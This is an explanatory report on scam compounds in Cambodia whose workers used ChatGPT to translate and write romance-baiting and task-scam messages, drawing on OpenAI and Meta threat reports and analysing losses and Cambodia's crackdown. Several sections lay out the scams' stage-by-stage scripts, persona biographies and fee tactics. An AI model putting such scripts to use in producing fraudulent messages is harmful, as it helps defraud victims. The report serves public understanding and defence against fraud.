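# Cambodia-based scam networks that used ChatGPT: the cases OpenAI reported in February 2025

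## Scam compounds in Cambodia and OpenAI's report

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to operate from Cambodia. A cluster is a set of accounts that investigators judge to belong to the same operation. One cluster ran a romance and investment fraud in Japanese, Chinese and English. The other ran a fake-job fraud and translated its chats between Urdu and English. Both used ChatGPT mainly to translate and write short messages. OpenAI described the two clusters separately in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), a collection of eight case studies, and stated no link between them.

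The first fraud is called romance-baiting. An older name, "pig butchering", is still common, though many people now avoid it as dehumanizing. The scammer builds affection or friendship with a stranger online, then steers that person into a fake investment, often in cryptocurrency. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, explained in *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (November 2024) that the target may get small withdrawals early on. The scammers disappear once the target wants the whole sum back or has nothing left to send.

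A task scam offers high pay for trivial online work, such as posting five-star reviews. The target watches supposed earnings grow on a screen, then learns that withdrawing them requires a payment. The earnings are fake, and victims generally lose the money they pay to withdraw them.

### How a scam compound works

Much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, guarded sites where criminal groups run online scams, often with trafficked or coerced workers. ("Scam center" is the broader term for any workplace that runs such scams.) According to Meta, compounds became a major source of romance-baiting and other scams in the Asia-Pacific region during the COVID-19 pandemic. The groups advertise attractive but fake jobs on local job boards and recruitment sites, and the people who turn up find that the real job is scamming strangers, often under threat of physical abuse.

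Work in the compounds is repetitive and divided among workers. Meta judged that criminal syndicates tightly script much of it so they can run it at scale. Some workers, often with automated tools, send a generic opening message to very large numbers of people. Others take over when someone replies, and work more slowly to win the person's trust and ask for money. Cambodian authorities opened a raided complex in Kampot province to reporters in February 2026, and what the reporters saw was consistent with this account. There were computer rooms, studio booths, scripts for use on Thai victims and a fake Indian police station, according to News On AIR's *Cambodia* (2026).

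The workforce is very international. DVB's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has counted people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds, and that recruiters now advertise for speakers of German, Polish, Norwegian and several other European languages. An employer who wants Norwegian speakers evidently has trouble reaching Norwegian victims without them, so a cheap, fluent translation tool would appeal.

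A worker who deceives people under threat of a beating is both committing a crime and suffering one, which makes it hard to separate offenders from victims. Other workers are not forced, and their share may be growing. In *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*, Le (2026) found that people who apply voluntarily, out of desperation or for the pay, increasingly fill these jobs. Some now post CVs on the messaging app Telegram, listing the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have supervised.

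### The Poipet network

OpenAI's later report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) gives an unusual look at the management of a scam network that very likely operated from Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet. Press reports have repeatedly connected the city to scam compounds and trafficking. OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. The network's members ran several frauds at once, using dating personas to introduce fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold, posing as staff of gambling sites, and impersonating police officers who demanded fines for invented crimes. They used ChatGPT to translate and write their messages and to produce images of forged passports and legal notices.

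Users of the same accounts also made social media advertisements with ChatGPT. The advertisements offered "chatter" jobs in Poipet and promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. The users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions of visa overstays and incentives for recruiting others. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape, and whether trafficking victims forced into scamming could themselves be prosecuted.

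These details fit debt bondage, in which a worker cannot leave until a debt to the employer is paid off, and the employer controls how fast that debt grows. The employer can add the price of a flight that was offered for free, or a fine for working too slowly. OpenAI did not show that this happened to any particular person, and it wrote that it could not determine individual circumstances. A harsh workplace that people are free to leave could also keep ledgers of fines and loans, but the talk of detention and escape makes it hard to believe that the whole network worked that way.

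OpenAI reported that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, based on the scammers' own messages. Users mentioned individual victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses.

### The scale of the industry

When OpenAI published its February 2025 report, a widely cited estimate came from the US Institute of Peace, which the US Congress founded. The institute estimated that criminal groups were forcing up to 300,000 people to scam others and were stealing about $64 billion a year worldwide as of the end of 2023. Meta repeated the estimate in its 2024 post. The dollar figure is now out of date, but the head count has changed less. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, cites the UN human rights office for a figure of at least 300,000 people in the industry, many of them trafficked. This figure is a minimum, whereas the older one was a maximum,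 and it includes people who work willingly.

UNODC's current estimate, from a threat assessment released in July 2026, puts 2025 scam losses at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. The range covers East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven*. Most of the money was lost to investment fraud, and China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses in the region, according to The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026).

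UNODC counted losses by where the victims live, so that range does not measure the income of Cambodia's compounds. The total leaves out savings an American loses to a compound in Poipet but includes money a South Korean loses to a gang outside Cambodia. It also has no separate figures for task scams or romance-baiting.

Press reports said losses had at least tripled since 2023, when UNODC's estimate was roughly $18 billion to $37 billion. That is more exact than the estimates allow, because UNODC (2024) based the earlier figure only on victims in East and Southeast Asia, while the new one also covers Australia and New Zealand. Losses very probably did rise steeply, since even the bottom of the new range is more than double the top of the old one, and two fairly small countries are unlikely to explain most of that increase.

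### Cambodia's crackdown

Cambodia has cracked down on the compounds since OpenAI banned the two clusters. The government began its campaign in July 2025, after years of foreign pressure, and set up a Commission for Combating Online Scams to run it that November. In March 2026, lawmakers unanimously adopted a law against online scams, with sentences of up to life in prison. Asialink's *Cambodia’s crackdown on scams needs a concrete and durable strategy* explains that the law, which took effect in April, covers illegal recruitment and forced labor as well as fraud. Cambodia also extradited Chen Zhi and Li Xiong, two influential Chinese businessmen who had become Cambodian citizens and whom investigators regard as kingpins of the trade.

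The government had pledged to close the centers by the end of April 2026. In June, Amnesty International reported that the authorities had intervened at only 24 of the 86 sites it had identified as scam centers (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). At the end of August, the commission announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale operations and said that no compounds remained in the country.

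Outside observers disagree about Cambodia's claim to have wiped out the compounds. In ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026), Mark Taylor, an anti-trafficking consultant who once headed an anti-trafficking program in Cambodia, called confidence in the claim "severely misplaced" and pointed to continuing recruitment. Michael Brosowski of Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese anti-trafficking group, was more hopeful, saying that some compounds had certainly closed and that calls for help from trafficked people had dropped drastically, though not to zero. His account of the drop is useful evidence because it doesn't come from the Cambodian government.

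In late September, Prime Minister Hun Manet repeated the claim at a conference in Phnom Penh. By then Taylor agreed that the government had closed most of the large compounds, but said it had done comparatively little about the criminal organizations behind them or the Cambodian business and political elites who protected and profited from them, according to ABC News' *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds* (2026). In October, The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) also reported hardly any arrests among the well-connected people whom the United States has linked to the fraud. The government has not published a full list of the sites it raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026), so outsiders cannot check its count against Amnesty's.

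The official figures also have problems. The commission gave one set in August and another in November, both starting from July 2025. The November set appears in Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026).

| | August announcement (to August 20, 2026) | November announcement (to October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 793 investigated, 624 raided | 972 |
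| Foreigners deported or repatriated | 58,266 | 23,760 |
| Suspects in pretrial detention | 3,477 | 5,032 |

The two deportation totals cannot be counts of the same thing, because the later one covers about ten more weeks but is less than half the size, so they should not be added together or treated as a trend. The August total may include everyone the authorities sent home during the campaign. Thairath Online reported that only 22,045 of the 58,266 were directly involved in scam operations. That month, an immigration official said in The Star's *Cambodia deports nearly 18,000 foreign cyber-scam suspects this year* (2026) that there had been more than 50,000 deportations since January, about 17,700 of them of scam suspects and the rest for invalid documents. If the November figure counts only scam workers, it would be a small and plausible increase on 22,045, but this is a guess that the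 commission has not confirmed.

If the site counts are comparable, the authorities dealt with well over a hundred further locations in the weeks after they announced that no compounds were left. This need not contradict the announcement, since Hun Manet spoke of *large-scale* compounds and acknowledged that syndicates were breaking up into smaller units. In July, a UNODC analyst gave much the same account in Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026), saying that the big sites were destroyed and the operations moved into villas and other properties, which made them harder for the Cambodian police to find.

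Others left the country. Le reports that in October, police in Vietnam's Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners with running romance scams from a rented hotel, with equipment and data from Cambodia. Sri Lankan police had arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime by May. The raids left thousands of trained scam workers in Cambodia looking for work, without money or papers, and did not cancel any debts they owed. Taylor told Le that the bosses were trying to hire them back.

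### What OpenAI could and could not see

The two clusters in the February 2025 report predate this crackdown, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from that one document. It is a threat report, a technology company's account of misuse it found on its own service. OpenAI began publishing such reports a year earlier.

Investigators read what users typed into ChatGPT and what the model produced in reply, connect accounts that behave alike, and look for the same text elsewhere on the internet. They can firmly match a comment written with ChatGPT if it turns up under a public Facebook post, but when the text reads like one half of a private chat, they can usually only infer where it went. Scammers who cannot read their target's language have to paste in the target's replies for translation, so OpenAI could follow both sides of some conversations.

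OpenAI could not trace the payments, which happened on other companies' services or through banks. It wrote that it had no view of whether the transactions mentioned in the romance-baiting chats took place. For the task scam, it said it could not independently verify anything outside its own tools. Invented profits are standard in both frauds, so a sum of money in a chat message is rather weak evidence that anyone paid it.

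The report also does not allow an estimate of the clusters' size. OpenAI did not say how many accounts, workers or targets either Cambodian cluster had, although elsewhere in the report it counted five accounts in an Iranian case and "dozens" in a fraudulent employment scheme. The investigators saw only the messages that someone ran through ChatGPT, and a worker who already wrote good English or Japanese may have had little reason to use it.

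The evidence for the location is also uneven. OpenAI wrote that both operations "appeared" to originate in Cambodia but did not explain how it knew. Meta provided some support for the location of the romance-baiting network. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta investigated and traced related activity to a "newly stood up scam compound" in the country. The report mentions no compound in connection with the task scam, which OpenAI began to examine after a tip from Meta. It also does not describe working conditions in either network, so whether the workers were free to leave is unknown.

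## The romance-baiting network

### How the case came to light

Meta made the case public before OpenAI did, in a post on scam centers published on November 21, 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes down millions of accounts related to ‘pig-butchering’ scams* (2024) covered the post the same day. Meta described the activity it had traced to the new compound in Cambodia after OpenAI's tip, and said the scammers were trying to target people in Japanese and Chinese.

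OpenAI banned the accounts before it shared its findings, so the bans must predate Meta's post, but it is unclear by how much. Nukta's *OpenAI removes users in China, North Korea suspected of malicious activities*, a Reuters story, noted that the company gave no timeframe. OpenAI published its own report on February 21, 2025, exactly three months after Meta's post. It later called this the first scam disruption it had published.

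The two companies' descriptions of the network partly support each other. Meta investigated because OpenAI tipped it off, so it did not discover the network independently. But Meta has its own records of Facebook and Instagram accounts, and it was Meta that connected the activity to a compound. It did not explain how it made that connection, or say how many of the more than two million scam-center accounts it removed that year belonged to this network.

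### What the scammers did with ChatGPT

The people behind the accounts seem to have worked mainly in Chinese, and they used ChatGPT for public comments and for private chats.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write short comments, which they posted on Facebook, X and Instagram while posing as young women. Most of the comments were replies to posts by real people. Golf came up so often that OpenAI suspected a deliberate strategy, while politics and current events came up only occasionally. The targets were typically men whose public profiles suggested they were over 40, and many worked in medicine.

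OpenAI did not say why the scammers preferred doctors who played golf, but the obvious guess is that they expected them to have money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They found that workers screen targets early for wealth, loneliness and trustfulness, and infer wealth from things like occupation and lifestyle. A worker who sees a medical job and a golf hobby on a public profile can do part of that screening before sending a message.

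Some of the posts were months or years old when the network replied to them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a verified account on X replied to a tweet that was almost six months old. In another, a Facebook account joined a golf discussion under a post that was over a month old. Workers presumably found such old posts by searching for a topic rather than reading a feed.

Both of those fake accounts used photos of the same American fashion and beauty influencer. OpenAI judged that the scammers had copied at least some of their profile pictures from real models or influencers rather than generating them with AI.

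The private chats took up more of the accounts' activity. The scammers had ChatGPT translate short messages between Chinese and either Japanese or English, as people would when using a translator during a conversation. OpenAI described no automated chatbot here, unlike in the later Cambodian scam it named "Date Bait", so workers apparently moved the messages in and out of ChatGPT by hand.

Sometimes they asked not just for a translation but for a reply in a certain voice, such as that of a flirtatious young woman. Some gave ChatGPT a long biography of the invented woman, including her name, education, job, location and hobbies, to guide its answers. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes another likely Cambodian network that worked in much the same way, often pasting in targets' messages and asking ChatGPT to continue the conversation in character.

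The biographies typically said the woman dabbled in online investment, a detail that was harmless in the first week but useful later. A survivor of a compound in Myanmar described a very similar persona to Gressel and colleagues: a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, longed for love and occasionally made small investments. The job made her look financially independent, and most men would not ask much about it.

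### Who the targets were

OpenAI's two descriptions of the targets do not quite match. In February 2025, it wrote that the output was mostly in Japanese and Chinese, with some English, and did not give the men's nationality. A year later, in a brief summary of the case, it wrote that the network "frequently targeted American men in their 40s" in the medical professions by replying to their posts about golf.

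Both descriptions could be true. The later one covers only the first contact, so the scammers may have used golf comments to reach Americans and found Japanese targets in some other way. The network probably did have Japanese targets, since Meta also mentioned Japanese and OpenAI found that the network used LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan.

The Chinese output is harder to interpret. The workers were translating incoming messages into Chinese for themselves, so ChatGPT would have produced plenty of Chinese text even if none of the targets spoke the language. Meta's statement that the scammers were targeting people in Chinese is better evidence of Chinese-speaking targets. The Record's *Meta says it has removed 2 million accounts* placed the targets "in Japan and China", but Meta named only the languages, and many Chinese speakers live outside China.

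OpenAI has not explained why it later singled out Americans. The 2025 case study is longer and was written closer to the investigation, so it is probably the better guide to the network as a whole.

### From a golf comment to a fake trading app

OpenAI described six stages that the scammers commonly followed. It noted that the stages match public reporting on such scams, so neither ChatGPT nor this network seems to have invented them. In some compounds, bosses dictate the sequence. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who says he spent four months captive in a compound in Myanmar, told Reuters that his bosses' scripts set out the scam day by day over a week, including when to bring up cryptocurrency (*ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Reuters could not verify all of his story, but about a dozen other forced workers gave similar accounts.

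The Cambodian network's scams started with a public comment on someone's post. ChatGPT wrote the comment, which often ended in a question to draw a reply. The scammers chose whose post to answer and ran the fake account, which used borrowed photographs.

If the target responded, the scammer probably moved to direct messages, though OpenAI only inferred this from the short, conversational text it saw. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers use these first exchanges to learn the target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue.

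The scammer soon suggested moving to a more secure messaging app, often within a few days. ChatGPT supplied the wording and the excuse, for instance that the woman did not trust social media or was about to go somewhere without access to it. According to Gressel and colleagues, the move begins to isolate the target and takes the conversation out of reach of the social media company's safeguards. In Japan, the private app is usually LINE. In Fukuoka Prefecture, scammers were using LINE when they pitched the fake investment in over 90% of the social media investment and romance fraud cases in 2025, according to the prefectural police's *令和７年中のＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺の認知状況等について* (2026).

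Once a chat moved from Facebook to LINE, Meta could no longer follow it, but OpenAI still could for as long as the worker used ChatGPT to translate the messages. This may help explain why OpenAI noticed the network and Meta then learned of it from a tip.

In the romantic stage, the scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate increasingly affectionate and intimate messages. When a target asked for pictures of the woman, they made excuses, perhaps because they had only an influencer's published photos and could not supply new ones. In 34 interviews that Gressel and colleagues conducted from late 2024 into 2025, insiders from other compounds described brief "verification" video calls with swapped faces as routine. OpenAI did not mention any such calls in this case.

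*How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by DVB, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a compound in Myanmar. His bosses gave him four days to make each victim fall in love with a fictional Singaporean woman. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift. OpenAI gave no comparable figures for the Cambodian network, so it is unclear whether its workers were under similar pressure.

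The woman then boasted of a large profit from foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, and often credited the advice of a relative who worked in finance. She urged the target to invest too and offered to guide him. The scammers again used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, ordinary workers hand the target over to senior staff around this point, because a clumsy request for money could waste weeks of effort. OpenAI did not report whether this network did the same.

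In the last stage, the scammers tried to persuade the target to transfer money into a trading app, and praised the profits he was supposedly making. Much of the deception happens in the app itself. Adnkronos' *Japanese Police Warn of Investment Scams amid Stock Boom* (2026) reports that victims in Japan typically start with small sums, see fake balances with apparent gains, and receive advice to invest more. A trafficking victim from a compound in Sihanoukville, on Cambodia's coast, told Gressel and colleagues that a ready-made copy of such a platform cost a little over $200.

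ChatGPT's known contribution to this network was text. It also helped at the end of the scam, when a victim tried to withdraw the supposed profits and the scammers answered with an excuse, such as a fee to be paid first. OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT built the app or produced the false balances. According to OpenAI, the Poipet network, which it disrupted in 2026, did use ChatGPT to create an image of a fake cryptocurrency trading interface.

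OpenAI has since adopted a shorter list of stages for scams in general: the ping (cold contact), the zing (stirring emotion) and the sting (extracting money). It uses this network's golf comments as an example of a ping.

### Did anyone lose money?

Many of the scammers' attempts failed. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the scammers to leave them alone, and some of the public posts drew no response. This is not strong evidence that the business was failing, because comments take little effort to write and scammers expect to drop most of the people they contact. A few large payments could make up for many ignored posts. A newly opened compound might also have had inexperienced workers, though OpenAI did not suggest this as a reason for the failures.

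Some chats mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not confirm the payments, but it took the mentions as a sign that the scammers had defrauded at least some of their targets. The inference is reasonable, though the sums alone would not be enough to support it.

The better evidence of losses is that people tried to withdraw their profits. Someone who asks for a withdrawal has usually paid something in. Some targets may have only been pretending to believe the scammer, or may have received a fake bonus without making a deposit, but such cases are unlikely to explain every request, so some people probably did lose money.

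The size of a transaction also does not show how much a person lost in total, because victims of this fraud often pay repeatedly. In the Fukuoka police figures, the average loss per romance scam in 2025 was about 9.63 million yen, or more than $60,000, and about 83% of those scams used an investment pretext. The police did not connect these cases to the Cambodian network, and their average covers only cases known to them. People who lose a small sum may be less likely to report it, which would push the average up.

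Outsiders cannot work out the network's conversion rate, the share of people contacted who end up paying, without a count of targets. Meta might be able to use the comments and messages on its platforms to estimate how many people the scammers approached, but its post did not include an estimate. The number who paid would have to come from victims, banks or cryptocurrency exchanges.

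## The task-scam network and a similar one found in June 2025

### The February 2025 cluster

Meta alerted OpenAI to the task scam, whereas it had learned of the romance-baiting network from OpenAI. OpenAI investigated and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, but did not say what Meta had noticed.

The people behind the accounts mainly had ChatGPT translate short messages between Urdu and English, according to OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025). OpenAI did not say which language they spoke and which their targets spoke. Its one example of the advertised pay is in dollars, but a scammer could quote dollars to almost anyone, so the example doesn't show which language the targets spoke.

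The workers played two roles. The "recruiter" posted advertisements for well-paid remote work, and the "mentor" followed up with targets and taught them the job. Mentors produced more of the messages, probably because one advertisement can reach many people but everyone who answers needs a separate conversation. Telegram was apparently the main platform, though WhatsApp, SMS and employment forums and groups also came up in the chats.

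The workers also occasionally used ChatGPT to proofread text for websites that appeared to copy the names and look of luxury design, fashion and travel brands. The mentors claimed to be recruiting for those brands, so a target who wanted to check the employer could look at a convincing website.

OpenAI divided the scam into eight stages:

1. The recruiter advertises remote work at high pay for little effort, for example $300 a day plus bonuses for a few hours' work.
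2. The mentor contacts the target, claims to work for one of the luxury brands, and explains that the job is to submit five-star reviews to the brand's site.
3. The mentor reassures the target that the company is long established. If the target is still uneasy, the mentor claims to have fallen for a scam once too, and promises that this job is safe.
4. The mentor offers training, usually on Telegram. The target gets a "training account", files 25 to 35 reviews a day and watches the "earnings" rise quickly.
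5. The mentor offers a "special" or "ultimate" review with a bigger bonus, and stresses how rare it is and how lucky the target is to get it.
6. Once the earnings reach a certain level, the mentor asks for an "activation fee" to release them, and if necessary urges the target to borrow from friends or family.
7. If the target balks, the mentor becomes increasingly aggressive, makes comparisons with more efficient workers, and warns that the earnings will be lost.
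8. If the target pays, the mentor makes excuses for why the money still cannot be withdrawn, and often asks for more.

Someone paid $300 a day for 25 to 35 reviews would earn roughly $9 to $12 per review. OpenAI did not say whether the training accounts used that rate, but any rate near it is far too high for clicking a few times and writing a sentence of praise.

### Why people pay to collect their wages

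The activation fee makes no sense as a business practice, because an employer who owed someone $2,000 could subtract a $200 fee and send the remaining $1,800. But the target has watched the balance grow for days and may by now think of it as money already earned.

Suppose, with those same invented figures, that the target isn't sure whether the balance is real. Paying $200 looks worthwhile on average if they think there is more than a 10% chance of receiving the $2,000. The scammers can lower that threshold to 5% for free by changing the balance on the screen to $4,000. Few people do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why even a rather suspicious person might pay. Their mistake is to overestimate the chance of receiving the money, which is close to zero.

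*Paying to get paid* (2024), from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a similar mechanism. People deposit money to avoid losing what the app shows they have earned. They may see the deposit as temporary because they expect to get it back with their commission. Once they have paid, the next demand puts the first deposit at stake as well as the earnings.

Many people also told the FTC that they received small payouts at first. A real payout is much better evidence that the job pays than a number on a screen, and it costs the scammers little if the target later deposits hundreds of dollars. OpenAI did not mention such payouts when it described the February cluster.

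### Did the February scam work?

Some targets were highly skeptical. Mentors sometimes asked targets why they had stopped replying, which suggests that many people dropped out. OpenAI judged from this that the scam "likely had a low overall conversion rate", though it gave no number.

That judgment is plausible but, as with the ignored romance-baiting comments, a low rate does not mean that the scam lost money. OpenAI also thought, based on some of the conversations and on reports elsewhere online, that at least some people had paid. The excuses in the eighth stage support this, as the withdrawal requests did in the romance-baiting case. OpenAI did not publish any payment amounts.

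### How common task scams are

The FTC appears to have last counted task scams separately from other job scams in its December 2024 report. About 20,000 people reported task scams in the first half of 2024, compared with about 5,000 in all of 2023.

FTC staff estimated these figures by reading a random sample of 500 job-scam reports for each year and applying the share that described task scams to all job-scam reports. They found no task scams in the 2020 sample, 28 (5.6%) in the 2023 sample, and 194 (38.8%) in the sample from the first half of 2024. Sampling error cannot explain the increase from 2023 to 2024.

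Reported losses to job scams in general rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, according to FTC data. Merritt (2025), in *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*, reported that the FTC received 19% more reports in the first half of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and that people lost almost $300 million. For the last quarter of 2025, KJRH, a local American television station, cited FTC figures of 25,002 reports, $150.4 million in losses and a median loss of $2,000. These last figures also cover business opportunities.

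It is unclear how much of this money went to task scams, but they seem to be an important part of the increase. The FTC (2025) found that they helped push up older adults' reported job-scam losses by nearly 300% between 2023 and 2024. Younger adults were still much more likely to report losing money to job scams.

These figures cover only reported fraud, and most victims never file a report. Research cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. The rate could be even lower for task scams. The FTC warns that paying people to rate or "like" things online is illegal, so some victims may be reluctant to tell the authorities that they thought they were being hired to do this.

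### Operation "Wrong Number"

In June 2025, OpenAI reported a second task scam that likely came from Cambodia. The scammers had sent a job offer by SMS to an apparently random set of UK mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) takes its name from that message.

The workers wrote in Chinese. They used ChatGPT to translate their targets' messages into Chinese and their replies into the target's language, most often English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda (the main language of Rwanda), German or Haitian Creole. OpenAI's investigators also used AI translation tools to read the chats.

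ChatGPT wrote the SMS that reached the investigator. The message directed people to WhatsApp, where the scammers referred respondents to a "mentor" on Telegram. Some chats also mentioned another messaging app, BonChat.

The first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram, however, did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were routine and would suit almost any target, so the scammers could have written them once and pasted them into every chat, whereas a reply to a particular person's question in Kinyarwanda needed a new translation. Another company's chatbot could also have written them, since OpenAI can only rule out its own models.

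The scammers claimed to represent companies in a range of businesses, including stock trading, scooter rental and the sale of social media likes. They repeatedly used the names Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co., which public reports had already described as alleged task schemes. OpenAI did not verify what the companies were, but it found that Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users, likely in Cambodia, had produced messages that supposedly came from them.

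For one job, the scammers offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like. OpenAI found sellers on online marketplaces charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, or under one cent each, so the offer was more than 500 times the going rate. No advertiser would pay that much, which means any money the "employees" received must have come from somewhere else.

Public reports suggested that some of these companies charged new recruits substantial joining fees, then used part of the money to pay existing "employees" just enough to keep them interested. This is how a pyramid scheme works, and it explains why the scammers encouraged people to recruit others. It may also explain why OpenAI found genuine social media users defending the companies, since people who had been paid or had brought in friends had reason to hope that the employer was real.

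### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI first used its three stages, the ping, the zing and the sting, to describe this case. The emotion the zing stirred up here was enthusiasm for the job. The original report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), gives the fullest account of how Wrong Number fits these stages.

For the ping, the scammers offered unusually high wages or promised high returns on stocks. One message written with ChatGPT went to eight phone numbers in a group chat, and one recipient left immediately. Ping messages were a minority of what the network produced with ChatGPT.

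The zing consisted largely of translated conversations, in which task instructions alternated with encouraging messages about earnings and bonuses. Some targets saw how much they had supposedly earned, or received a small payment to build trust. The scammers pressed others to bring in new members, sometimes by hosting dinners.

In at least one case, a user asked ChatGPT to write an entire conversation in which several invented people discussed their earnings. A single scammer can now use a chatbot to write every part in such a conversation. In 2024, the FTC described a similar trick in which scammers invited hesitant targets to a group chat where fake experienced workers told success stories, though it didn't mention AI.

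For the sting, the scammers asked for a deposit of up to several hundred dollars soon after the target joined, or for a "handling fee" on an investment. They also told people to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant", promising to reimburse them later. One Telegram message asked for only £20 worth. Someone who would refuse to send a stranger several hundred pounds might risk £20, and would then have practised making the transfer.

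OpenAI could not measure how many people the network reached. But some "employees" demanded refunds, which is good evidence that they had paid, and reports from outside ChatGPT were further evidence of payments.

The February task scam also fits the three stages. The job advertisement and the mentor's first message are the ping; the reassurance, training and special task are the zing; and everything from the activation fee onward is the sting. This shorter breakdown makes different frauds easier to compare, but it hides details such as the training account, which was a large part of how the February scammers persuaded their targets.

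### The rent-a-scooter announcement

In August 2025, Meta announced that it, WhatsApp and OpenAI had disrupted scams run from a scam center in Cambodia. According to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025), the scammers offered payment for fake likes, recruited people into a rent-a-scooter pyramid scheme, and lured others into cryptocurrency investments.

The activity Meta described is almost certainly Wrong Number. Meta did not use the name, but it credited OpenAI's reporting and described the same route, from a text message written with ChatGPT to WhatsApp and then to Telegram, where the target had to like TikTok videos. The scooter scheme also matches Lightning Shared Scooter Co. Meta wrote of several scam efforts, so it may have included related activity that OpenAI had not described.

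Meta's announcement strengthens the case for a Cambodian origin. OpenAI had written only that the operation was highly centralized and likely came from Cambodia, while Meta said it had linked the activity to a scam center there. Meta did not name the center or explain how it made the link.

WhatsApp also said it banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of 2025. That figure covers scam centers in general, and neither company has said how many of the accounts belonged to this network. The BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* described the offer of cash for likes as a way to promote the scooter scheme, but Meta listed the two as separate offers.

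### Were the two task scams connected?

OpenAI has not linked the February network to Wrong Number, the similar one found in June 2025. In both, workers used ChatGPT mainly for translation, a mentor on Telegram guided the target through trivial tasks, and the target had to pay to receive more. Most of these features are standard for task scams, so they are weak evidence that the same people ran both networks.

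The two networks also differed. The February workers translated between Urdu and English and used the names of luxury brands. The Wrong Number workers used Chinese, wrote to people in at least six languages, and mostly posed as obscure companies. They also made some small payments and urged targets to recruit others, neither of which OpenAI reported in February.

These differences do not rule out a common owner. Meta says scam centers typically run many campaigns at once, so a single center could have separate teams for Urdu and Chinese speakers. But Meta has publicly tied only Wrong Number to a particular center, and there is no direct evidence that the February workers worked for that center.

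## How much AI adds to the fraud

Scammers can run both romance-baiting and task scams without AI, so the money they steal while using ChatGPT is a poor measure of what it adds. A better measure is uplift, which is how much AI improves an offender's reach, speed, cost or success rate over what the same offender could achieve without it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same sense.

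Nobody seems to have directly measured how much more a scam compound steals with AI. That would require comparing how much two similar teams stole, one with a chatbot and one without. US reports of task scams rose sharply in the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the whole scam industry was also growing, so the timing doesn't show how much AI contributed.

### Two views of the same trade

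In October 2025, OpenAI reported that most of the scam activity it had disrupted added AI to existing methods. Every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and at larger scale, typically by translating, writing messages and producing social media posts. The more elaborate uses also relied on old tricks. One operation, probably in Cambodia, invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts appeared to be discussing their investments. The scammers had translated the conversation from Chinese in one block.

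In February 2026, OpenAI said that how scammers reach people plays a significant role in their success, however much they use AI. It noted that a Russian-linked influence operation posted a single batch of AI-written posts that got anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, probably depending on how popular the posting account was.

This shows that AI-written text does not guarantee an audience, but it is weak evidence about how much AI added, because every post in the batch came from AI and there were no human-written posts from the same accounts to compare them with. Distribution can also depend on AI, because an advertisement aimed at Indonesian men is of little use to a Chinese-speaking gang that cannot answer them in Indonesian.

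Gressel and colleagues expect a larger change. They argued in December 2025 that most of the work in romance-baiting is scripted, repetitive text chat that a language model could do, and that the syndicates will probably automate it.

The two positions are compatible so far, since OpenAI described what scammers had done with its models and Gressel and colleagues predicted what scammers will do. It is still unclear whether AI-written conversation only lowers the existing business's costs or lets a much smaller gang run it.

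OpenAI also argues that AI protects the targets of scams. In October 2025, it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The company is judging its own product and did not explain how it counted. It can only count the scams it notices, so counting any it missed would lower the ratio.

Even if accurate, the estimate is not very reassuring. OpenAI said people used ChatGPT to check for scams millions of times a month, so if it counted both uses the same way, scammers used it at least hundreds of thousands of times a month. The two uses also don't offset each other one for one, because a check might save someone's retirement fund or only confirm what they already believed.

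### Languages

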